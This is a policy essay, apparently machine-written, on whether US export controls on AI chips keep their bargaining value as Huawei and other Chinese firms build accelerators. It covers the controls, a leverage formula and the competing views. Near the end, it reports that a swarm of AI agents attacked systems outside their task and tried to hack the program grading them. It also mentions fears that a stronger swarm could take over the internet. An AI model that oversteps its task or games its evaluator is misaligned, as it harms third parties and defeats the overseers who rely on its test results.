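# Are US chip controls losing their bargaining value as China builds its own AI accelerators?

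## What the chip controls restrict and why they can be bargained with

The United States requires a licence to export advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, along with the memory those chips use and many of the machines that make them. These chip controls took their present form in October 2022. American officials have defended them on national security grounds, mainly out of fear that advanced AI will strengthen China's armed forces. Since 2025, Washington has also used them in trade negotiations. Some people concerned about the dangers of AI hope the United States will relax some restrictions in exchange for China accepting limits on how it develops the most capable AI systems. Such an exchange depends on China wanting what the United States withholds. Huawei and other Chinese firms now make their own AI chips, and Beijing discourages purchases from Nvidia, the American company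 that dominates the market. Analysts disagree about whether these developments are reducing the controls' bargaining value.

### Three layers of control

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model's output is good. Training and running a model both consist mostly of multiplication and addition. An AI accelerator is a chip built for this arithmetic, and it performs many thousands of operations in parallel, where a general-purpose processor performs a few. Leading developers need accelerators in large numbers. A single Nvidia H200, at its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take some 3,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H200s would take just under four months, and longer in practice, since no chip sustains its rated speed. Developers need more accelerators to try out ideas and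 to serve users once the model is finished. A government can therefore limit computing power, or "compute", by limiting the number of chips.

The first layer of control covers finished accelerators. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H200 scores about 15,800. These controls take effect quickly because they block chips that Chinese developers could otherwise buy and switch on within months.

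High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the second layer, consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the accelerator, which would otherwise sit idle much of the time for lack of data. HBM is scarce everywhere. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) attributes much of an estimated 50% rise in the cost of ordinary memory in the last quarter of 2025 to manufacturers shifting production to HBM. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers the export rules, placed HBM under export controls in December 2024. According to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), that rule added eight entries to the control list and revised eight more, covering memory, chipmaking equipment and related software. The HBM control matters a great deal to Huawei, which must find memory for every accelerator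 it makes, but little to Chinese buyers of American accelerators, because an H200 comes with its memory already attached.

The third layer, chipmaking machines, also affects what China can produce for itself. In *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, Esposito and Sergi (2026) call these machines "perhaps the most genuine chokepoint" in the competition. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light. China has been unable to buy these since 2019 (Esposito and Sergi, 2026). SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips which others design), has instead used older deep-ultraviolet machines and exposed each wafer several times. It has made 7-nanometre chips this way, and reportedly the next generation, 5-nanometre, but at high cost and with many defective chips. The control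 on the older machines has large gaps. It applies only to named Chinese factories, and foreign suppliers still service the machines already installed. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would make the ban countrywide.

Exporters can still legally sell restricted products to China if BIS grants them a licence. BIS decides applications under a published policy, which may be a "presumption of denial", where it refuses almost every application, or "case-by-case review", where it may approve. Washington can therefore give China relief by moving a product from the first policy to the second, without repealing anything. Through its "foreign direct product" rules, the United States also claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign companies make with American technology, so the controls bind TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that manufactures Nvidia's accelerators.

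### The rules from October 2022 to January 2026

BIS issued the first comprehensive rule on 7 October 2022. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's trade-law bulletin *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, the rule restricted powerful accelerators, certain chipmaking machines, and transactions that would support Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia responded with versions of its accelerators for the Chinese market that calculated as fast as the originals but exchanged data with one another more slowly, which kept them under the limit.

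In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by judging chips on their processing performance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November, says the rule was meant to further restrict China's access to technologies for military modernisation. The licence requirement now also covered chips for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so chips for a subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence just as chips for its parent in Shenzhen did. BIS also blacklisted two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that foundries now needed a licence before sending them chips. Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the new limits, the H20, which had much less processing power than its best chips.

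Until 2025 American governments declined to discuss export controls with Beijing in trade talks. *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, describes how that changed within a few months. In April 2025 President Trump imposed steep tariffs, and China answered by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American car, chip and arms makers depend on. That month the administration also stopped sales of the H20. The two governments agreed in Geneva to de-escalate, but the Commerce Department then warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend accelerators anywhere in the world broke American rules, and Beijing regarded the warning as a breach of the truce. Shortly before the next talks, in London in June, the United States placed new controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a petrochemical gas with no obvious military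 use. It withdrew both when China promised to resume mineral exports.

Washington had thus imposed controls to trade them away. Several weeks later it announced that Nvidia could sell the H20 to China again, and then that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the US government 15% of the revenue. Observers saw the renewed sales as a concession in return for minerals. Chinese officials denied this and called it a unilateral American decision. If the denial was sincere, the United States gave something up for nothing. But Beijing may not have wanted to admit how much it wanted the chips, and the public account doesn't settle which explanation is right. Just Security proposes that Washington separate "foundational" controls, which it should never trade, from "transactional" ones, which it imposes to gain something in a negotiation. The difficulty for an AI agreement is that the controls China most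 wants lifted are those with the strongest claim to be foundational.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. It moved accelerators with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on several conditions:

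- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test samples from each shipment on American soil.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to customers for use in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

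The relief applied only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Chinese companies' data centres in other countries still faced a presumption of denial.

The licences came with a 25% charge. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the arrangement as permission to sell in exchange for payment to the government. The payment is an import tariff, which Trump imposed by a separate proclamation on 14 January, according to *The H200 Paradox* (2026), a post by the data-centre contractor Introl. The form matters because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control statute forbids fees for licences. An import tariff can apply to chips made in Taiwan that must enter the United States for testing, because they pass through American customs.

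Permission did not lead to immediate sales. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had still sold none there when the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement was asked about H200 approvals in Congress on 24 February 2026. This was partly because Beijing limited purchases.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully let a Chinese developer use accelerators that nobody could ship to that developer without a licence. Esposito and Sergi mention a Shanghai start-up that used Nvidia's Blackwell chips,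 a generation newer than the H200, through an arrangement in Indonesia.

On 16 November 2026 BIS filed an interim final rule to restrict this remote access. Such a rule can take effect while the public may still comment, and this one did so three days later. BIS (2026) disclosed in a press statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. The rule's text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), uses "Super Intelligence" throughout where earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", following a presidential order on terminology, but the chips are the same.

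Under the data-centre rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced accelerators needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H200s, less than a tenth of the 10,000-chip cluster in the example above. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large customer across several buildings. Operators who already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shopper or social-media user sees next,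 are exempt.

BIS will review these applications case by case, so Washington can tighten or loosen this control one licence at a time. That makes it easy to use in bargaining.

The rule also requires a licence for shipments of accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips.

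Chinese chip designers that use foreign foundries also face tighter rules. In 2023 and 2024, Huawei obtained millions of processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip) from TSMC by ordering them through a front company, Sophgo, according to the House Select Committee on China's *AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026). BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires a foundry to treat an advanced logic chip as a restricted accelerator unless it can show otherwise. A foundry could do so if BIS regarded the designer as low-risk, or if a trusted company packaged the chip and confirmed that it had too few transistors to be a powerful accelerator (JD Supra, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*). The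 November rule removes some of these routes, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located, which makes a shell company in a third country a less promising way for a Chinese firm to have its own designs made abroad.

Beijing objected at once. ChinaTechNews' *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called the rule "typical economic coercion", and the commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. The objections came hours before Trump was due in Shenzhen to meet Xi Jinping. They suggest that rented compute had some value to China, though governments also protest against measures that do them little harm.

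### What gives relief its value

Leverage is what one side can gain in a negotiation by offering or withholding something the other side wants. How much the United States can gain by offering relief from the chip controls depends on what China gets if no deal is made, its outside option. For China this consists of the accelerators it can make, plus any it can smuggle or rent. The relationship can be put in a simple formula:

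leverage = p × (R − O)

Here R is the value to China of the compute it would have with relief, O is the value of the compute it would have without any deal, and p is China's estimate of the probability that the relief will last. As a simplification, the formula treats relief that Washington later withdraws as worthless. A delivered chip keeps working after a policy change, whereas an operator can cut off rented compute in a day. Doubt about whether relief will last should therefore reduce the value of an offer of chips less than that of an offer of remote access.

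Nobody outside China knows O with any precision. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing about 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country of manufacture, so goods that travel through Malaysia or Indonesia would produce such a gap. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so Nanos and colleagues rely on the very high price per unit to argue that many of the machines contain accelerators. This is good evidence that the flow is large, but it is less reliable for estimating the exact size. Whatever that size, better enforcement would lower O and so raise American leverage, even while Huawei's production pushes O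 up. According to the same report, Chinese companies are still allowed to build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

The recent record gives China reason to put p well below one. Washington stopped H20 sales and reopened them within a few months. By statute, BIS can change licensing policy without notice or public comment, and the H200 rule took effect the day it was published, so a reversal could come just as fast. Congress may also intervene. The AI Overwatch Act, which a House committee advanced in January 2026, would give both chambers 30 days to block an export licence and would prohibit licences for anything stronger than the H200. Esposito and Sergi argue that each reversal makes the United States less credible as a supplier and speeds up Chinese self-sufficiency. If they are right, inconsistency both lowers p and raises O.

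Washington can bargain by offering to relax a control or by threatening to tighten one. An offer to sell finished accelerators loses value as Chinese firms become able to make enough good ones themselves. A threat to cut off machines, spare parts and servicing remains effective as long as the factories that make the Chinese accelerators depend on foreign equipment, and it may become more effective as China relies more on those factories.

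Once Washington carries out a threat to impose a restriction, it can offer to lift that restriction. The November rule turned one such threat into a restriction on rented compute.

A wasting asset loses value over time whether or not anyone uses it. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, holds that the controls have clearly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance, which would make them a wasting asset that loses value partly through its own effects. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates the compute gap in 2030, here the ratio of the compute installed in the United States to the compute available to Chinese firms. If Chinese chip production grows slowly, the gap is 17 to 1 under strict controls and 5 to 1 under a policy of selling and renting to China.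 If production grows quickly, the gap is 5 to 1 under strict controls and 3 to 1 under selling and renting.

If the American total is about the same under both policies, relief would therefore multiply Chinese compute by more than three in the slow case and by less than two in the fast one. By that measure, China's progress roughly halves what the United States has to offer. But relief raises China's compute as a share of America's by about 14 percentage points in the slow case and 13 in the fast one, which is almost no decline. The right measure depends on whether Beijing cares about multiplying its own compute or about closing the gap with the United States, and Rhodium's figures don't show which.

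When the United States should seek an agreement on AI risk depends partly on whether the value of relief from the chip controls is falling, and how fast. If the US government expects a rapid fall, it has reason to seek an agreement soon, while China still has something to gain from the chips. If the value is holding up, or if enforcement is raising it, the government could wait for better terms. If Beijing already places little value on American accelerators, an agreement would have to rest on something other than chips.

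## The view that the controls reduce their own value

Many critics of the chip controls think the controls themselves are making relief less valuable. In their view, a Chinese AI developer that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from a Chinese chipmaker, which spends the revenue on improving its product. After each year of controls, China therefore has less reason to make concessions for American chips. In the formula above, the controls raise O. The usual example is Huawei, which the United States cut off in 2019, three years before the first comprehensive chip rule.

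### Huawei after 2019

Huawei was China's leading supplier of telecommunications equipment, and American officials feared that its products would become the backbone of 5G mobile networks worldwide, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. By then Huawei had designed an AI accelerator, the Ascend 910, which TSMC manufactured in Taiwan. Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it was making a successor, the 910B. This was only slightly better than the original, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. In September 2023 Huawei announced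 a smartphone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC.

The cut-off therefore set Huawei back two or three years. But it also gave the company a reason to pay for domestic manufacturing that it had previously done without, and gave SMIC a large customer willing to accept high costs and many defective chips.

The rules of 2022 and 2023 then kept Nvidia, Huawei's main competitor, from selling its best chips in China. Until then, Chinese AI companies had overwhelmingly used American technology and written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, according to *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026). To win customers, Huawei now had to beat only Nvidia's weakened chips rather than its best ones, and some buyers would take whatever Huawei could deliver. Castro, who works at ITIF, argues that this protected demand paid for more research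 and production capacity. Smaller Chinese chipmakers benefited too. Cambricon, a Beijing company, made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2024, and its revenue rose sharply in the first half of 2025, according to The Wire China's *Chinese companies are looking to list again* (2025).

Customers who move a model onto an unfamiliar chip also find faults that the chipmaker can fix, and they write code that later customers can reuse. In 2025 DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, delayed a model after persistent technical problems with training it on Chinese chips, as two analysts from the conservative Heritage Foundation recount in the Washington Examiner's *Supercharging China's AI capabilities would be a mistake* (2025). DeepSeek optimised its next major model, V4, to run on Huawei's Ascend. V4 doesn't prove that Huawei has solved the earlier problems, because running a finished model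 is easier than training one. But DeepSeek, which many other developers copy, has now done much of the software work. A company that has rewritten its software for Ascend would have to pay again to return to Nvidia, so lifting the controls would not restore the old dependence.

Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment have also gained share in their home market, from less than 15% before the controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, according to CSIS figures cited by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech. Suppliers in other countries have taken some of the business that American firms lost. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose significantly after unilateral American measures.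 Both trends weaken the American threat to cut off equipment, although neither gives China the extreme-ultraviolet lithography it lacks.

The controls' largest effect may have been to make Chinese companies more willing to buy Chinese chips. Beijing had wanted to depend less on American technology for years, but a cloud company that complied would have been using worse chips than its competitors. Once there was a risk that Washington would cut off the supply at any time, companies had a reason to keep a Chinese supplier as insurance. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes this as an alignment of Chinese actors who had not been fully committed to Beijing's policy before.

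Huawei is a less clear-cut example than critics suggest, however. Some of its recovery depended on millions of dies it obtained from TSMC through Sophgo, which was a failure of enforcement rather than a result of Chinese manufacturing. Its best potential customers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, also compete with it in cloud computing and would rather not rely on it for chips. Some of them are designing their own.

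### What the critics want instead

People who accept this account disagree about what Washington should do. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants to sell good American accelerators to China. He argues that Chinese developers would then keep writing for CUDA, Huawei would lose revenue, and Nvidia would have more to spend on research. Huang has attributed the restrictive approach to a "loser" mentality. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025, made a similar case inside the White House. According to Brookings, the H200 decision was meant to make Chinese companies dependent on chips somewhat weaker than Nvidia's best, so that they would not bother to develop their own.

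Nvidia, which wrote off $5.5 billion when the United States stopped H20 sales, has a commercial interest in this view. The evidence that lost sales hurt American innovation is mixed. CEPA's *US China tech controls face problematic diagnosis* reports a New York Federal Reserve estimate that controls cut the market value of American firms by $130 billion and reduced their profitability and employment. But CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* studied 30 large semiconductor companies and found no effect of the recent controls on their innovation.

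Huang's approach is also hard to reconcile with bargaining, because a government that sells chips to preserve dependence can't also withhold them to obtain an AI agreement. Dependence on Nvidia would give Washington leverage, but Chinese companies would stay dependent only while they believed that Washington would not cut them off. The Internet Governance Project makes this point about "weaponized interdependence", political scientists' term for using a central position in a network to coerce others. It argues that those who fear exclusion look for alternatives.

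ITIF, whose supporters include corporations, would relax the controls on chips but keep those on chipmaking machines, because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". By the same reasoning it applies to chips, however, a ban on machines should create Chinese toolmakers, just as a ban on accelerators creates Chinese accelerators. The position makes sense only if the machines are much harder to replace, which is plausible for lithography and less so for etching, where Chinese firms already supply about 40% of the domestic market. ITIF's own modelling also suggests that Chinese chipmakers would not gain the most from lost American sales. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that a complete break with China would cost American firms about $77 billion in semiconductor sales in the first year, of which mainland Chinese firms would gain about $9 billion and South Korean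 firms $21 billion. But the model covers all semiconductors, and China's share of the gain would probably be larger in accelerators, where Nvidia has few foreign rivals.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) would take chips out of the discussion of AI risk altogether, and they reject any "transactional quid pro quo" in which China gets better chips in return for restraint. They want technical experts from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, with each side adopting whatever it finds useful. They cite as precedent the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his support conditional on the other's, because each already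 favoured the policy.

That article leaves open how strict the controls should be. MacCarthy (2026) argues for relaxing them in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, published in November, just after Huang resigned over reports about personal conduct (Nvidia reinstated him later that month). "All export controls do is facilitate the Chinese government's push to self-sufficiency," MacCarthy writes. Brookings' *Ball game's over* shares his view of the Chinese market but does not go that far, since it says Chinese models lag American ones because the controls have caused a shortage of compute. Google is an unrestricted donor to Brookings, which states that donations do not influence its authors.

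Cooperation without offering chips in return should work for precautions that benefit the country taking them, such as better testing. It is less promising for limits on how fast companies develop their most capable systems, because a country that slowed down alone might fall behind. People hope to get these limits in exchange for access to chips.

Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, regards the controls as a poor bargaining chip for different reasons. Its paper *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to widespread smuggling and to developers such as DeepSeek, which have used better algorithms and memory management to make their models cheaper to train and run. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". The paper proposes adding limits on the compute that anyone can use for training, restrictions on how people can query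 powerful models, and checks on who rents access through the cloud. It doesn't propose relaxing the existing controls.

Smuggling clearly improves China's outside option, but the effect of efficiency gains is less certain. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given model also doubles what a developer can do with each additional chip, so a country with few chips may want more just as much as before. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, whose company is the standard example of such gains, has said that money was never the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips" are.

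Supporters of restrictions can have commercial interests too. According to a Reuters report cited by the Internet Governance Project, Micron, the largest American maker of memory chips, is a driving force behind the MATCH Act, which would restrict the machines available to its Chinese competitors.

### Evidence that denial speeds up replacement

In September 2026 several outlets reported research by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that seemed to confirm the critics' view. The bank had classified 229 companies that went public between 2022 and 2026 on Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology firms. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that about one in five of the 2026 listings targeted a "chokepoint", a product for which China depends on foreigners, up from fewer than one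 in ten in 2022. The share of companies that contributed more broadly to self-sufficiency rose from 41% to around 60%.

TechRadar also counts 21 chokepoint companies in 2026, 19 of them close to the semiconductor supply chain. That may be the count for the whole five-year period, since 21 is about 9% of the five-year total of 229. If 21 were a fifth of the 2026 listings, that year would account for nearly half of the total.

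These figures count companies that went public, and Chinese regulators have a large say in which ones do. Regulators began slowing new listings in August 2023. When they later hinted that they might ease the curbs, Morgan Stanley's analysts expected industrial and technology firms to benefit first, according to South China Morning Post's *China may ease IPO curbs*. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Beijing was encouraging chip and AI companies to list. The mix of listings would have shifted towards chips even if the number of such companies had stayed the same. Companies also have reason to describe themselves in terms that officials favour. InnoGrit, which designs controllers for data storage and won approval to list in mid-2026, promised a "fully self-sufficient" domestic storage industry, according to Global Times' *China's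 semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026). Morgan Stanley's count is therefore as consistent with the effects of Chinese industrial policy as with the view that American controls created these firms.

Better causal evidence comes from a 2007 rule that tightened US licensing for exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and dropped 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported products on the final list with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, before and after the rule. Relative to the second group, the first group's imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by about 90% of their earlier average, while its research spending rose by 49% and its patent applications by 41%. Chinese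 companies that had supplied the controlled products to the first group more than quadrupled their patent applications in the same technologies.

The comparison is imperfect because officials kept the products with the clearest military value on the list, and Beijing may have been supporting those more heavily anyway. Turning a patent into a product that matches the foreign one also takes much more work.

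Some studies of companies on the Entity List provide evidence against this view. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, matched Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not on it. They found that listing reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14% after adjusting for quality, and that the whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimated that listing cut a firm's revenue by 58% and its workforce by a third, but did not make it significantly more likely to fail. They also cite several studies in which listed firms patented more, so the effect on innovation remains in dispute.

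The critics' argument, however, is mainly about companies that supply the buyers the United States has cut off, as Chinese chipmakers do when an AI developer can't buy from Nvidia. The evidence on such suppliers is more consistent. Cao and colleagues also found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply sanctioned fields. Huawei and SMIC are both suppliers and targets of the controls, so they gain from a closed market but lose foreign machines, memory and manufacturing. None of these studies measures which effect is larger for them.

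### China's earlier drive for self-reliance

The main reply is that China had set out to replace American chips well before the United States restricted them. By ITIF's figures, the Chinese state created a chip investment fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion, about $47.5 billion, in 2024. The industrial plan "Made in China 2025" dates from 2015, and in 2020 Xi ordered government and industry to pursue "import substitution". Heritage analysts Jeff Smith and Bryan Burack conclude in the Washington Examiner that Beijing would not meaningfully slow down if the United States sold it more chips. They put Chinese spending since 2014 at over $150 billion. The Cipher Brief's *Export controls backfire* gives a similar industry estimate for the years through 2030, so some of that money has probably not been spent yet.

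Only part of this record supports the reply. Xi's 2020 order came after the United States had cut off Huawei, so it may have been a reaction. The 2014 fund and the 2015 plan came before the cutoff, so they can't have been reactions to it, and Huawei designed its first Ascend accelerator while it could still use TSMC.

China has also built up industries without any American ban to help it. In the early 2000s, Beijing kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while China UnionPay developed, and accepted worse service in the meantime, according to Brookings. But it let Tesla into its electric car market, and Tesla greatly strengthened a Chinese supply chain that now serves Tesla's competitors, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In older types of chip, which the United States has mostly not restricted, Chinese capacity grew four times faster than world demand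 between 2014 and 2025, and China now has about half of the world total, according to CSIS's study of localisation. If American sales did not prevent Chinese competitors in those industries, Huang's plan to keep China dependent looks doubtful.

But public money had not persuaded Chinese companies to switch to domestic suppliers. Eight years after the first fund, chip factories still bought most of their equipment abroad and AI developers still preferred Nvidia. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China's local production push* (2026) describes the effort as longstanding and says it accelerated once American restrictions began in 2019. Beijing's earlier policy probably explains the ambition and much of the money, and the controls probably led Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers. It is unknown how many years the controls saved China.

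If the reply is right and China would have made its own accelerators anyway, relief from the controls is still losing bargaining value, and Washington can't stop the decline by selling more chips.

With better data, researchers could estimate how much the controls contributed by comparing controlled and uncontrolled machines that received similar Chinese subsidies, much as Liu and colleagues compared listed and dropped products. If Chinese toolmakers progressed as much in both, the subsidies were probably responsible. Data on orders placed with Huawei while H20 sales were halted, from April to July 2025, would also help. Later orders are harder to interpret because Beijing began to discourage purchases from Nvidia.

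The November 2026 rule offers another test because it restricts rented compute only for Chinese customers above a certain size, while Beijing presses large and small customers equally to use Chinese chips. If companies just above the threshold order many more Chinese chips in 2027 than companies just below it, the American restriction will be the likely reason, unless too many companies have cut their rentals to stay below the threshold.

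## The view that the American lead will last and should be kept

Supporters of the controls generally accept that Chinese accelerators are improving, but argue that American accelerators are improving faster and that demand for compute keeps growing, so access to American chips could be worth more to China each year even as Chinese factories make more of their own. If so, offering to ease the controls has kept its bargaining value and may be gaining more. But many people who make this argument don't want Washington to bargain with the controls.

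Few people who hold this view think the lead is safe. In *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, Pensalwar (2026) urges Congress to go beyond the controls already on the way.

### A moving frontier

In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, compared the product plans of Huawei and Nvidia and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, cites a similar comparison, in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still be growing, since the percentage would also halve if Huawei's production grew by half while Nvidia's tripled.

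The bargaining value of the controls depends on how much compute China would gain if they were eased, compared with what it already has. Suppose Chinese firms can make 10 units of compute a year and easing the controls would let them import 20 more. Two years later they make 20 units, but each Nvidia chip is twice as fast, so the same number of imported chips would provide 40. Chinese output has doubled, but easing the controls would still triple China's annual supply, and the amount it would add has also doubled.

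The example assumes that Washington offers China the newest chips, but the January 2026 rule set a fixed ceiling, a TPP of 21,000, which doesn't rise when Nvidia releases a better chip. If the offer stayed at the older chip, relief would add 20 units to the existing 20 and only double the total. Permission to buy the H200 can therefore lose value even as permission to buy the newest chips gains value. The AI Overwatch Act's cap at the H200 would prevent Washington from offering the newest chips.

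Demand for compute is growing too. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, told a Senate committee that compute mattered more to the American lead than energy or talent. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Anthropic had an interest in choosing that remark, but the remark is still some evidence because it contradicts Beijing's public position.

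In *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Lennart Heim expected Chinese developers to keep releasing models close to the best American ones. He argued that the American advantage lay in total compute, which limits how many users a country's companies can serve and how many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) they can run at once. If so, a strong Chinese model is poor evidence that the controls have failed.

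### AI that helps build its successors

Anthropic also argues that the lead is likely to grow because a developer with more compute can run more experiments and so find more ways to train models efficiently, each of which makes all its chips more productive. As models take over more of the research, a country with several times as many chips would in effect have a much larger research staff. The industry calls AI building the next generation of AI recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it had made AI advance "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of that year.

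If he is right, an accelerator that reaches China in 2026 is worth more than the same accelerator in 2030, because the research it makes possible speeds up later research. The American advantage in chips would also not have to be permanent. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" in making frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for AI very likely fell within those years. In September he predicted that his proposals would widen the American lead over "the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). On this view, relief from the controls may well lose its bargaining value in the long run, but too late to matter.

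The evidence for this compounding is weaker than the evidence for the compute gap. In May 2026 Anthropic said the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, which is a small lead given the very large American advantage in chips. Anthropic says this is because Chinese companies have talented staff, get round the controls, and "distil" American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. The November 2026 rule on remote access offers a partial test. If the United States enforces it and the gap between the models still hasn't widened by the end of 2027, either compute matters less than Anthropic believes or distillation is offsetting the American advantage in compute.

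### Why a slowdown would need a lead

Amodei wants a lead partly so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. He published the September essay after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

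His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators access similar to employees', which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law hinders such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

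In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) paraphrases Amodei as saying that, until the third step succeeds, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could overtake them, and Amodei believes China could then "militarily dominate democracies".

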